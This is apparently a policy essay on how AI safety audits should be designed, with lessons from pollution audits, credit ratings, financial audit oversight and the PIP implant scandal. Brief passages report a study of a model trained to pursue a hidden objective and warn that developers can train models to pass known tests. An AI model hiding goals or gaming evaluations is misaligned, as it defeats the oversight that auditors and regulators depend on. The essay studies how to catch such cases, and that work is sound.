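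The right way to score a test depends on the danger. An agent that pays bills has to be right every time. If it gets each payment right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it has an 89% chance of getting four payments in a row right and only a 5% chance of getting 100 in a row right. For a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a network, the test should measure whether the system succeeds at least once in many tries, because a criminal can keep trying and needs only one success. The same goes for safeguards. If each attempt to get around a safeguard has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through. A safeguard that a developer reports as blocking 99% of attacks may therefore still fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

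The number of tests matters as well. If an agent passes 300 independent tests without a failure, an assessor can be 95% confident, by a standard statistical rule, that its true failure rate is below about 1%. An agent with that record that handles a million requests a year could still fail nearly 10,000 times. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the assessor would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. Automated testing makes this affordable for some tasks, but not for tests that need an expert to judge each answer.

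Results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, and recommend that findings expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. If a company updates its agent every two weeks and has it tested every 13 weeks, the tested version is in use for only about 15% of the time between tests. Quarterly testing is much better than annual testing, but requiring a new test after each major change would keep the results closer to the actual danger than either. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming the ones a company has selected, and to protect the criteria from gaming. A developer that knows the exact questions in advance can train a model to pass the test without making it safer.

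### When standards have worked

Standards have done best against dangers that are common, well understood and easy to count. In 2015 American card networks began moving the cost of counterfeit card fraud onto merchants that could not read chip cards. Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at merchants with chip readers was 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. The chip is hard to copy, merchants could see what they had to install, and the networks already counted fraud in dollars. But criminals moved some of their fraud online, where the chip offers no protection, so anyone judging a standard should also count related harms that it doesn't prevent.

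It also helps when the assessor investigates applicants instead of accepting what they write. BBBOnLine, the rival to TRUSTe, required applicants to join a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and undergo a detailed evaluation. Only three of its 287 sites in Edelman's sample were untrustworthy, although that number is so small that the difference from other sites could be due to chance. The program had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog, and it later stopped accepting new applicants. A legislature that wants strict checks of thousands of companies should expect to wait for assessors, or start with the companies that could do the most damage.

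Some AI dangers could meet these conditions fairly soon. Prompt injection happens often enough to measure, testers can attempt it thousands of times, and companies can report the attacks that succeed. A regulator could learn within a few years whether agents with good scores have fewer incidents, and change the test if they don't. Tests for rare disasters are much harder to check, since nobody can compare the disaster rates of certified and uncertified frontier models. A certificate for such a model should not protect its developer from lawsuits, because there is no record showing that the certificate predicts safety.

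A regulator can at least test the assessors of frontier models by planting a flaw and seeing who finds it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate. The three teams that could inspect the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could use the model only as an ordinary customer would, failed. A law could require assessors to pass a trial like this before they audit frontier models, and require developers to give them the access that the successful teams had.

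## How to check who chooses and pays the assessor

Even a competent assessor may have a reason to keep quiet about a flaw if the developer pays for the audit and can hire someone else next year. A bill's wording usually shows whether it creates this problem. If a developer must "retain" an assessor or "obtain" an audit, the developer will normally pick the assessor, negotiate the fee and decide whether to renew the contract. The main American proposals for independent verification organizations (IVOs) would typically work this way, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. One of them is the FRONTIER Act, which reached the House of Representatives in July 2026 and would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs.

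### When honesty pays

Suppose an assessor finds a serious flaw in a client's model, and the client will leave if the report mentions it. Reporting the flaw then costs the assessor G, the profit from keeping the client. Hiding it keeps that profit but carries a probability p of being caught and losing L. An assessor who cares only about money will report the flaw if p × L > G.

If an assessor charges a client $2 million a year and 30% of that is profit, it makes $600,000 a year. If the client would otherwise stay for five more years, G is $3 million. If the chance of being caught is 2%, the resulting loss must exceed $150 million, or 75 times the annual fee, for honesty to be more profitable. Some clients will stay after a bad report. If only one honest report in four drives a client away, honesty costs $750,000 on average and the loss must exceed $37.5 million, which is probably still more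 than a small audit firm is worth.

Professional pride changes the result because it deters lying even when nobody would find out. Someone who would want $4 million to sign a false report won't do it for $3 million, even with no chance of being caught. Many professionals feel this way about outright lies, but pride gives less protection on close calls. It also does little for the market as a whole if clients can switch to assessors who have less of it.

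A damaged reputation adds to L, because other clients may leave an assessor who is caught. Liability for damages adds to it too, but an assessor can't pay more than its assets and insurance cover, and a legal cap may set a lower limit. The table shows how likely detection must be for the expected loss to outweigh the $3 million, if every other client is also worth $3 million.

| What the assessor would lose if caught | Loss | Chance of being caught above which honesty pays |
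|---|---|---|
| Its only other client | $3 million | 100% |
| Damages up to a $10 million limit | $10 million | 30% |
| Five other frontier developers | $15 million | 20% |
| Fifty other clients | $150 million | 2% |

A large accounting firm that damages its reputation can lose far more than fifty clients. Arthur Andersen lost its business after the collapse of Enron, whose accounts it had audited. A frontier AI auditor can't have even fifty frontier clients to lose. A reputation for leniency may also attract clients who need an audit only to satisfy the law.

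A law can raise an assessor's chance of being caught, raise the loss from being caught, or lower G, the profit from pleasing the client. If a regulator assigns the assessor and fixes the fee, the client can't reward a favorable report or punish an unfavorable one, so G falls to zero unless the client offers a bribe or other work. But the assessor could still collect the fee and skip the audit. In the example, the work costs $1.4 million, and an assessor who invents the findings saves most of that. If the regulator repeats one audit in five and always recognizes invented findings, a penalty of just over $7 million is enough to make inventing them less profitable than doing the audit.

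### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A large experiment in India tested this combination of remedies. In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit annual environmental audits. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure the pollution, and send a report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The system had safeguards that would seem reasonable in an AI bill. Audit teams needed degrees in relevant sciences and had to be recertified every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could remove auditors who filed false reports and close plants that filed no reports.

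Even so, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors, plants and the board all said the audit reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, would have cost around 40,000 rupees. At the price plants paid, some auditors apparently skipped some measurements. The board expected inaccurate reports and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

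The researchers worked with the board to randomly place about half of 473 plants in a new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits, while the rest kept the ordinary one. In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks, to repeat 20% of the readings for the same pollutants at the same places in the plant. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500.

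Late in the second year, the researchers also back-checked some plants in the ordinary system without warning the auditors. The table shows readings for particulates, the fine dust and soot from boilers. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic meter.

| Share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
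| Back-checks | 19% | 14% |

In the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, while the back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit but the back-checks did not, so the clustering can't be explained by plants cleaning up only as much as the law demands. Auditors seem to have written down numbers low enough to pass and high enough to be believable. They did this even for some plants whose emissions were well below the limit, presumably because inventing a reading was cheaper than taking one.

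Across all pollutants, the new system cut false reports of compliance from 29% of readings to about 5%. In the second year, fifteen audit firms worked in both systems, and they reported higher pollution in the new one. The improvement therefore can't be due only to better firms joining the new system. This is encouraging for people who design mandates, because better rules can get more honest reports from existing assessors.

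About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Plants in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less, or 28% less according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was small enough to be chance. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the ordinary system and shrinks by a third to nearly a half when the most extreme readings are capped, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

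The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits seem to have reduced pollution where the regulator was likely to act on them, so an AI regulator that never punishes anyone should not expect the same result.

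Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They stress that these figures rest on strong assumptions, including the value of cleaner air and water.

### Which part of the reform mattered

The experiment changed how auditors were chosen, who paid them and how much, and how their work was checked, all together, so it can't show how much each change contributed. The sample was too small to test each change separately. A legislature that adopts only the cheapest part can't count on an 80% fall in false reports.

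When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with the ordinary one. The researchers had not assigned the bonus at random, so something else could have caused the rise, but the timing fits an effect of the bonus. Auditors who had recently faced a back-check also became more accurate at plants in the ordinary system, perhaps because they realized that checks could happen there too. Higher pay alone probably would not have worked, since an unmonitored auditor can keep the extra money and go on inventing readings.

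Evidence from other markets helps because their rules changed or fixed fewer things at once. New York State fixes the price of a vehicle emissions test but lets the owner choose the garage. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests conducted at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by just under 0.1 percentage points. That is a small change, but 93% of cars passed anyway. The paper estimates that with one more rival, about one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead.

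Cars in busy areas may differ from cars elsewhere, so Bennett and colleagues adjusted for model, age, mileage and neighborhood. Facilities that test only their own organization's vehicles, such as a police department's, provide a better check. They have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of competing garages nearby. At ordinary garages, the effect was concentrated in cars built before 2001, which the testing rules made easier to cheat on. New garages, which needed to attract customers, responded more strongly to competition than established ones.

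New York car owners whose cars failed inspection were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year. Looking for an assessor who will give a pass is known as audit shopping. Customers can do it beforehand, by choosing a garage with a reputation for leniency, or afterwards, by seeking a second opinion. The garages can't offer discounts, so leniency is one of the few ways they can compete. The risk of punishment was modest, as the state revoked or suspended only 175 inspection licenses in 2010, fewer than 2% of the total. A bill that fixes the audit fee but lets AI developers choose the assessor could produce the same kind of competition.

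Audit shopping works even when every assessor is honest. Suppose five careful assessors each have an independent 20% chance of missing a certain flaw. A developer that hires one of them has a 20% chance of a clean report, but the chance rises to 67% if it can hire all five in private and publish only the best result. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can already strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. They recommend standard contract terms to prevent shopping. A law could also require developers to notify the regulator when they hire an assessor, so that there is a record of audits that end early or are never published.

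Credit ratings show what can happen when only the payer changes. In July 1974 Standard & Poor's began charging the companies that issue bonds instead of the investors who buy them. Its competitor Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses Moody's as a benchmark, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds between 1971 and 1978. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors paid it, and the difference disappeared once issuers paid. Its ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, worth $51,000 a year in lower interest at 1974 prices. They rose only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, such as those likely to bring the agency higher fees.

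Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, interprets the rise more favorably. A company may share more private information with a rating agency it has hired, and Bonsall finds that issuer-paid ratings became relatively better at predicting default. Both explanations could be partly right. Jiang and colleagues also counted weaker credit as a sign of greater conflict, and private information probably matters most for companies with weak credit, so their comparison can't fully separate the two. For AI, Bonsall's argument supports giving assessors inside information, but it isn't a strong reason to let developers choose them, because a law can order a developer to open its systems to an assessor it did not choose.

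Italian mayors used to appoint the auditors of their towns' finances, but a 2011 reform had auditors assigned at random instead. The reform reached towns at different times, so *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compares towns that had switched with towns that had not. Towns with randomly assigned auditors improved their budget surpluses and repaid more debt, and the improvement was larger where auditors had been most at risk of capture. Together with the New York tests, this suggests that a client's power to pick the assessor causes much of the harm, even when the client can't bargain over the price.

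### What governments kept from the experiment

Gujarat's board approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012, but needed the High Court's permission and did not begin until January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither an auditor nor an official can steer a plant towards a friendly firm. Plants pay a fixed price for the audits. Back-checks at the plants had still not started by 2019, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). No official explained the delay, but 3ie suggests that the board may have lacked staff or money, or that the existing auditors may have used their influence. The system Gujarat adopted therefore differs from the one the experiment tested, and the experiment's results do not show how well it works.

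India's national Environment Audit Rules, which the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August 2025, have a different gap. They provide for random assignment, but they also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company under audit, among an auditor's tasks. They leave the amount and method of payment to later guidelines. They ban auditors with financial ties to the company, but Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not address conflicts that come from how the auditor is paid.

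A clause requiring random assignment of assessors does little if another clause in the AI bill lets the developer commission its own audit and submit that instead. Anyone reading the bill should check for this, and should also find out who sets the fee, whether the developer can end the contract early, and whether anyone will repeat part of the assessor's work.

### Why frontier AI is harder to audit this way

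Forty-two audit firms took part in the first year of the Gujarat experiment, and hundreds of plants needed audits. Frontier AI has a handful of developers and few qualified assessors. Random assignment is more valuable in such a small market in one respect, because losing a single client would hurt an auditor badly. But an assessor who can't lose the audit may still hope for consulting work or a job at the same developer, and the two will probably deal with each other again. Random assignment therefore needs limits on other business between assessor and developer.

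A frontier auditor also needs time to learn how a developer works. If this costs $600,000 and the fee is $2 million a year, changing assessors every year would mean spending 30% of the fees on learning. With a three-year assignment, the share falls to 10%. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for this kind of work. A longer assignment is safe only if the developer can't end it early, since otherwise the assessor again has a reason to please the developer.

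Secrecy makes it less likely that anyone will catch a false report. Farmers in Gujarat could see that factories were polluting an irrigation canal, and they went to court over it, but hardly anyone outside an AI developer would notice a flaw in a model that only the developer's staff use. To back-check such a model, a second team would need access to the same secrets. Developers will resist giving that access, sometimes with good reason.

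Deciding what the second team should measure is harder. Gujarat's auditors and back-checkers used the same methods, so a large, repeated difference between their numbers was good evidence against the auditor. A regulator can make a similar comparison with an automated AI test if the developer preserves the exact version the assessor examined and its settings. But when experts search a model for weaknesses, two honest teams may find different ones, so a missed flaw would be weak evidence of dishonesty. Penalizing every disagreement would also encourage assessors to report trivial problems to be safe.

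These companies can easily afford to have some audits repeated. Six audits at $2 million each cost $12 million a year, and repeating one in five would add an average of $2.4 million. It would be harder to find a second team that is qualified and has no ties to the developer or the first assessor. A regulator could save the second team's time by repeating only the automated tests and checking the records of the rest. Those records would show whether the first assessor did the work, but not whether the work was done well.

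Planted flaws can test an assessor's honesty as well as its skill. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. They treat back-checks as a good substitute because pollution varies anyway. For AI, Rahman's idea may be more practical than a full second audit, since a regulator would know what the assessor should have found. But the developer would usually have to help plant the flaw, and a developer that wants its assessor to look good could tell the assessor about it.

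### Who knows which assessors are competent

Developers can reply that they must choose the assessor because only a few can do the work, and a random draw could assign them one who doesn't understand the model. AI Frontiers describes a related argument for the IVO approach as a whole, that private verifiers are closer to the technology than any agency is. The concern about competence is serious, because in Italy random assignment had larger benefits when the auditors had more expertise. Vannutelli thinks this may point to a trade-off between avoiding bias and having good information.

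Suppose a developer chooses an expert who finds 90% of serious flaws but reports only half of them, so the public learns of 45%. A less skilled assessor who reports everything would tell the public more if they found over 45% of the flaws, but less if they found only 30%. Random assignment is therefore a bad idea when most candidates are incompetent.

A regulator can make a good list of candidates without letting developers choose from it. Gujarat drew only from certified auditors and assigned more plants to firms with more teams. An AI regulator could test applicants, keep separate lists for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and draw from the list that fits the audit. Developers could help design the tests. They know a lot about which assessors are competent, but they also know which are lenient, and a law that let them choose couldn't stop them from using that knowledge to pick a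 lenient one.

Compromises over who chooses the assessor leave the developer with more control than they seem to. Suppose a list has ten competent assessors, two of whom are lenient, and the developer knows which two and wants one of them.

| Who chooses | Chance that the developer gets a lenient assessor |
|---|---|
| Random draw | 20% |
| Random draw, but the developer may reject one name | 38% |
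| Developer picks from three names drawn at random | 53% |
| Developer picks from the whole list | 100% |

A developer should still be able to object to an assessor for a specific reason, for example that the assessor also works for a competitor. If the regulator decides whether the objection is sound, the developer is much less able to shop for a favorable assessor than if it could reject assessors without giving a reason.

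Sometimes only one assessor will be qualified, and random assignment then does nothing. Connecticut's pilot program, for example, allows at most five IVOs, so if they specialize, only one might be qualified to do a biology audit. The state could still set the fee, stop the developer from ending the contract early, and pay a university or a government institute to repeat some of the tests.

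## How to check who supervises the assessors: lessons from financial audit

Even when a regulator assigns the assessors and sets their fees, someone has to check whether they did the work. For almost 70 years, the law guaranteed American accountants a market while they largely supervised themselves. In 2002 Congress transferred that supervision to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that inspects the auditors of companies publicly traded in the United States.

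### How accountants won a guaranteed market

In 1933, while Congress was writing the first federal securities law, Arthur Carter, head of New York's society of certified public accountants, urged a Senate committee to make companies that sell shares to the public hire independent accountants to check their books. Some senators wondered whether government auditors should do it instead. Senator Alben Barkley asked who audited the accountants, and Carter answered, "Our conscience." Congress gave the work to the private profession, and a second law in 1934 let the new Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) require annual audits.

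The profession later added some formal supervision. From 1977, the large firms reviewed one another every three years under a program run by the AICPA, the accountants' professional body. A Public Oversight Board supervised the program, but its money came from the firms. In 2000, the board planned special reviews of whether auditors were independent of their clients, and the AICPA section that funded the board refused to pay for them.

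Audit firms also worked to limit their liability for bad audits. They were among the main supporters of a 1995 law that made it harder for investors to sue and, in most cases, had each defendant pay only its own share of the damages. Congress passed it over President Clinton's veto.

### The fight over consulting in 2000

By the late 1990s the five largest audit firms earned more from consulting than from audits. Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, worried that an auditor would not challenge a client's accounts if doing so put a larger consulting contract at risk. In June 2000 the SEC proposed to bar auditors from designing their clients' financial computer systems and from doing most of those clients' internal audit work.

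Arthur Andersen, Deloitte, KPMG and the AICPA fought the proposal. Ernst & Young, which had just sold its consulting business, and PricewaterhouseCoopers, which was trying to sell its own, accepted most of it. Each firm's position matched its commercial interests. Some of the firms' customers also opposed the rule, including Kenneth Lay, the chairman of the energy company Enron, who wrote to Levitt about it. Many members of Congress opposed it too, and Levitt later said that some had threatened the SEC's funding.

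Opponents of the proposed rule argued that consulting helped auditors understand a client, and that nobody had tied it to a failed audit. The evidence was almost bound to be thin, because companies did not then have to publish what they paid their auditors. Later studies have disagreed with each other. The final rule let most consulting continue but made companies disclose the fees. When the first figures came out in 2001, the *Wall Street Journal* calculated that large companies paid their auditors $2.69 for other services for every dollar they paid for the audit. An AI mandate could require the same disclosure from the start at almost no cost.

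### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit in 2000 and $27 million for other work. In February 2001 a group of Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They knew Enron's accounting was aggressive, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. The next month, at Enron's request, Andersen removed Carl Bass, one of its own accounting experts, from Enron matters after he had objected to some of the company's methods. In November Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by $586 million over several years, and in December it filed for bankruptcy.

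An audit firm's reputation protects the public only if somebody at headquarters can overrule the partner who signs the audit, because the partner may gain from hiding a problem even when the firm would lose. Enron's fees were only about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so Andersen as a firm had far more to lose from a scandal than from losing Enron. Suppose that hiding a client's problem preserves $10 million of profit for the firm but has a 2% chance of causing a scandal that costs it $1 billion. The firm's expected loss from the scandal is $20 million, so it should want honesty. The partner might lose $3 million in future pay if the client leaves and $10 million if the scandal breaks, so the partner's expected loss from hiding the problem is only $200,000.

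Langenbucher sees a gap in the theory that reputation keeps auditors honest, because people inside a firm can do well by being known as accommodating. Demetrios Logothetis, in *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference* (2026), recalls press accounts that blamed Andersen's structure. Partners had strong personal financial incentives and local offices ran themselves, so the right accounting answer did not reliably prevail even when someone at the firm knew it.

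Andersen staff shredded Enron papers, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, long after the firm's clients and nearly all its staff had left. Deloitte had reviewed Andersen under the profession's own supervision program, run by the AICPA, and passed its quality controls. Andersen announced that result about a month after Enron's bankruptcy. None of the biggest firms had ever failed such a review.

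### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

The AICPA opposed the Senate's reform bill and preferred a milder one from the House. In June 2002, the telecommunications company WorldCom, another Andersen client, disclosed $3.8 billion of improper accounting. Within five weeks Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act by 423 votes to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate. Investors are normally too scattered to outweigh a profession's lobbyists, but they were paying attention for a few weeks that summer.

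| | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspects the auditors | Other audit firms | The PCAOB, yearly for the largest firms and at least every three years for the rest |
| Who hires the auditor | Usually the company's executives | An audit committee of independent directors |
| Consulting for audit clients | Mostly allowed | Banned in areas such as bookkeeping and designing financial systems |
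| How long one partner may lead an audit | Seven years, under the profession's rules | Five years |
| Internal controls | No general outside check | Management assesses them, and at larger companies the auditor does too |

Internal controls are the procedures that prevent or catch errors in a company's accounts, such as a rule that the employee who approves a payment may not also make it. Section 404(a) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires management to assess these controls, and section 404(b) requires the outside auditor to report on that assessment.

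Only two of the PCAOB's five members may be certified public accountants. The board can demand an auditor's working papers, the records of what the auditor tested and found, and it can fine firms or bar them from the market. The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its budget, which audit firms don't control. Most of the money comes from a fee on public companies and brokerage firms.

The company under audit still pays its auditor and may keep the same firm for decades. An audit firm loses almost nothing by replacing the partner in charge, but it loses the client if the company changes firms. When the PCAOB asked in 2011 whether it should make companies change audit firms periodically, many audit firms and their clients objected. The House voted 321 to 62 in 2013 to forbid such a rule, and the PCAOB dropped the idea. The European Union has required listed companies to change firms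 since 2016, generally after ten years.

### Whether inspections improved audits

American auditors all came under the PCAOB at about the same time, which makes a fair comparison difficult within the United States. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign auditors instead. The PCAOB must inspect foreign auditors of companies registered with the SEC, but some governments did not let its inspectors in. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect more often warned that a client might not survive, more often reported serious weaknesses in internal controls, and had clients that manipulated their earnings less. There was no observable difference between the two groups of auditors before inspections began, and the effect appeared both in countries with a local audit regulator and in countries without one.

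In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, DeFond and Lennox (2017) followed the same audit firms over time. After inspectors reported more failings in a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm issued more adverse opinions on its clients' controls, and its fees rose. More adverse opinions could simply mean that auditors had become nervous, but an earlier version of the paper reports that these opinions went to clients that deserved them. DeFond and Lennox also give two reasons why inspections might achieve nothing: inspectors do not pick audits at random, so fixing the failings they find may not fix the rest, and a stricter auditor runs a greater risk of dismissal.

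The benefits of inspection seem to extend to audits that inspectors can't review. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies in 55 countries whose shares did not trade in the United States, which left their audits outside the PCAOB's authority. Those audits improved after the PCAOB first inspected the companies' auditor.

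Audit firms also inspect their own work, with less lasting effect. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* found that audit teams could often predict which audits their firm would review and put extra effort into those. Effort returned to its old level after a good rating, but teams that got a bad one worked harder on that client in later years. Clients' accounts improved only at firms whose internal inspections the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, had not judged deficient.

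The PCAOB publishes its inspection results firm by firm. In the most serious category, inspectors conclude that the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The figures below come from Ho and Flook (2026), *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results for 2025*.

| Share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
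| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young (EY) | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

These rates don't describe all audits, because the PCAOB mostly picks those it considers risky. Small differences between firms also mean little, since 64 audits were inspected at each of the four largest firms in 2025 and only three deficient audits separated Deloitte from PwC. But the table still shows how much a mature, well-paid profession can get wrong 20 years after inspections began. The SEC's *Modernizing Audit Firm Quality Control Standards* reports that 46% of all audits inspected in 2023 had at least one significant deficiency, up from 34% two years earlier. For audits of brokerage firms, Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*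 (2026) reports a figure of 66% for 2025.

The Center for Audit Quality, the audit firms' association, reasonably replies that a deficiency rarely means the accounts were wrong, and that only one of the 312 audits the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts. But most companies' accounts are roughly right, so even an auditor who checks too little will rarely approve accounts that need correcting. A PCAOB statement on small audit firms makes a better objection, which is that published findings have no severity rating. Without one, an investor can't tell a dangerous failure from a dispute over judgment.

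### What section 404 cost, and who paid

In 2003 the SEC predicted that management's part of section 404 would cost the average company $91,000 a year. Two years later, in a survey by Financial Executives International, companies with average revenue of $5 billion put their total first-year cost at $4.4 million, including $1.3 million for the auditor. These companies were larger than average, and the SEC had left out the auditor's fee, but the forecast was still far too low. Much of the cost depended on the PCAOB's detailed audit standard of 2004, which the board replaced in 2007 to remove procedures it considered unnecessary. A legislature that requires an audit but leaves the standard to another body also lets that body determine much of the cost.

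The best recent account is the US Government Accountability Office's (GAO) *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025). Most companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares, or less than $100 million of annual revenue, need no auditor's report on their controls, and many newly public companies are exempt for up to five years. GAO found that audit fees at 98 companies that lost the exemption rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year it ended. That is about 0.2% of revenue for a $100 million company, for the auditor alone. In a survey that GAO cites, companies with over $10 billion in revenue spent about $1.8 million internally on compliance, or less than 0.02% of revenue. Shareholders bear both costs, which are proportionately higher for owners of small companies.

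One audit committee member told GAO that the time spent testing controls at a company had grown from 3,000 hours in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and audit fees from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the PCAOB's changing demands. PCAOB officials responded that the standard had not changed since 2007. Both could be right, because inspectors can make auditors do more work under the same written standard, as DeFond and Lennox's finding on fees suggests.

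The benefits are harder to see. According to SEC figures cited by GAO, an average of 2.5% of exempt companies, excluding newly public ones, had to make major corrections to their accounts each year between 2014 and 2016, compared with 2.7% of the smaller companies whose auditors did report on controls. This comparison offers little evidence that the audits help, although a good audit can also raise the number of corrections by exposing old errors. Another study in GAO's review found that, among companies whose accounts later proved unreliable, auditors had criticized the controls of 34% in advance and approved those of the rest.

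Peter Iliev, a finance researcher, compared companies just above and just below the $75 million threshold in the Act's early years. Section 404 made reported earnings more cautious, but on balance it lowered the market value of small companies. Modest benefits would justify the costs for large companies, but the case for applying Section 404 to small ones is weak.

In May 2026 the SEC proposed to exempt more companies from the section 404(b) mandate. The Center for Audit Quality's *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework* (2026) cites the SEC's estimate that about 60% of the companies now covered would become exempt. But the companies still covered would account for 93.5% of the value of all publicly held shares, according to Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*.

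The audit firms stand to lose these fees. Their association calls the exemptions too broad and argues that AI in financial reporting makes independent audits of controls more valuable. In a July letter to the SEC, it opposed any five-year exemption for newly public companies regardless of size. The state securities regulators' association, which sells no audits, also objects because investors would get less information, later and of lower quality (NASAA, 2026). The SEC was still holding meetings on the proposal in November, according to its list of comments and meetings. Legislators weighing an AI mandate should expect the same alliance of sellers and sincere supporters to defend it decades later, whether or not the evidence for it has improved.

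### A market with four large sellers

Eight large firms dominated auditing in the 1980s. Mergers reduced them to five, and Andersen's collapse left four, which audit companies worth about 80% of the American stock market. Sarbanes-Oxley did not cause the mergers, but it did push small auditors out of the market. In a 2011 study, DeFond and Lennox found that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing public companies after the Act, and that those who left had generally done poorer work than those who stayed. Supervision therefore removed some bad auditors but also reduced competition.

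Supervision of the largest audit firms is weaker because there are so few of them. In 2005 KPMG admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters. Prosecutors charged individuals but made a deal with the firm, which paid $456 million. An indictment might have destroyed KPMG, as one had destroyed Andersen, leaving large companies with only three firms to choose from. Some would have had fewer, because a firm that consults for a company can't also audit it. Frontier AI may start with even fewer qualified assessors, so a regulator's threat to ban one may not be credible unless someone else is ready to take over the work.

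### Leaked lists and false implants

Inspections lose much of their value if the auditor knows which files the inspectors will open. KPMG had done badly in inspections, and in 2015 it hired a PCAOB employee, Brian Sweet, who brought confidential lists of the KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. Another PCAOB employee, who hoped for a job at KPMG, later supplied more lists through a former colleague who had moved there. Senior KPMG partners used the lists to choose which audits their teams should review again before the inspectors arrived. In early 2017 a partner who had received the information reported it, and KPMG told the regulators and dismissed those involved. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating on internal training exams.

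The PCAOB had the legal powers it needed, but its staff wanted to work for the firms they inspected. Limiting moves from the PCAOB to those firms would help, as would choosing some of the files to inspect on the day of the visit, so that nobody can leak those choices in advance.

A certifier can miss fraud if it checks too little, as happened with the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP filled implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel, and hundreds of thousands of women received PIP implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, had certified PIP's quality system and design documents as a notified body. It visited PIP eight times in about ten years and announced every visit in advance, which gave staff time to hide the industrial gel. It did not inspect the implants or the purchase records, and the records would have shown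 that PIP bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. French government inspectors found the fraud in 2010.

TÜV Rheinland said, correctly, that PIP had deceived it. It also said it had done what the law required, and in 2017 the EU's highest court largely agreed, ruling that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or check business records unless they had evidence of a problem. Courts then disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, and a Paris appeals court ruled against it in 2021. A German authority had approved TÜV Rheinland as a certifier and a French agency was responsible for PIP's market, but for years neither noticed how little the certifier's visits covered.

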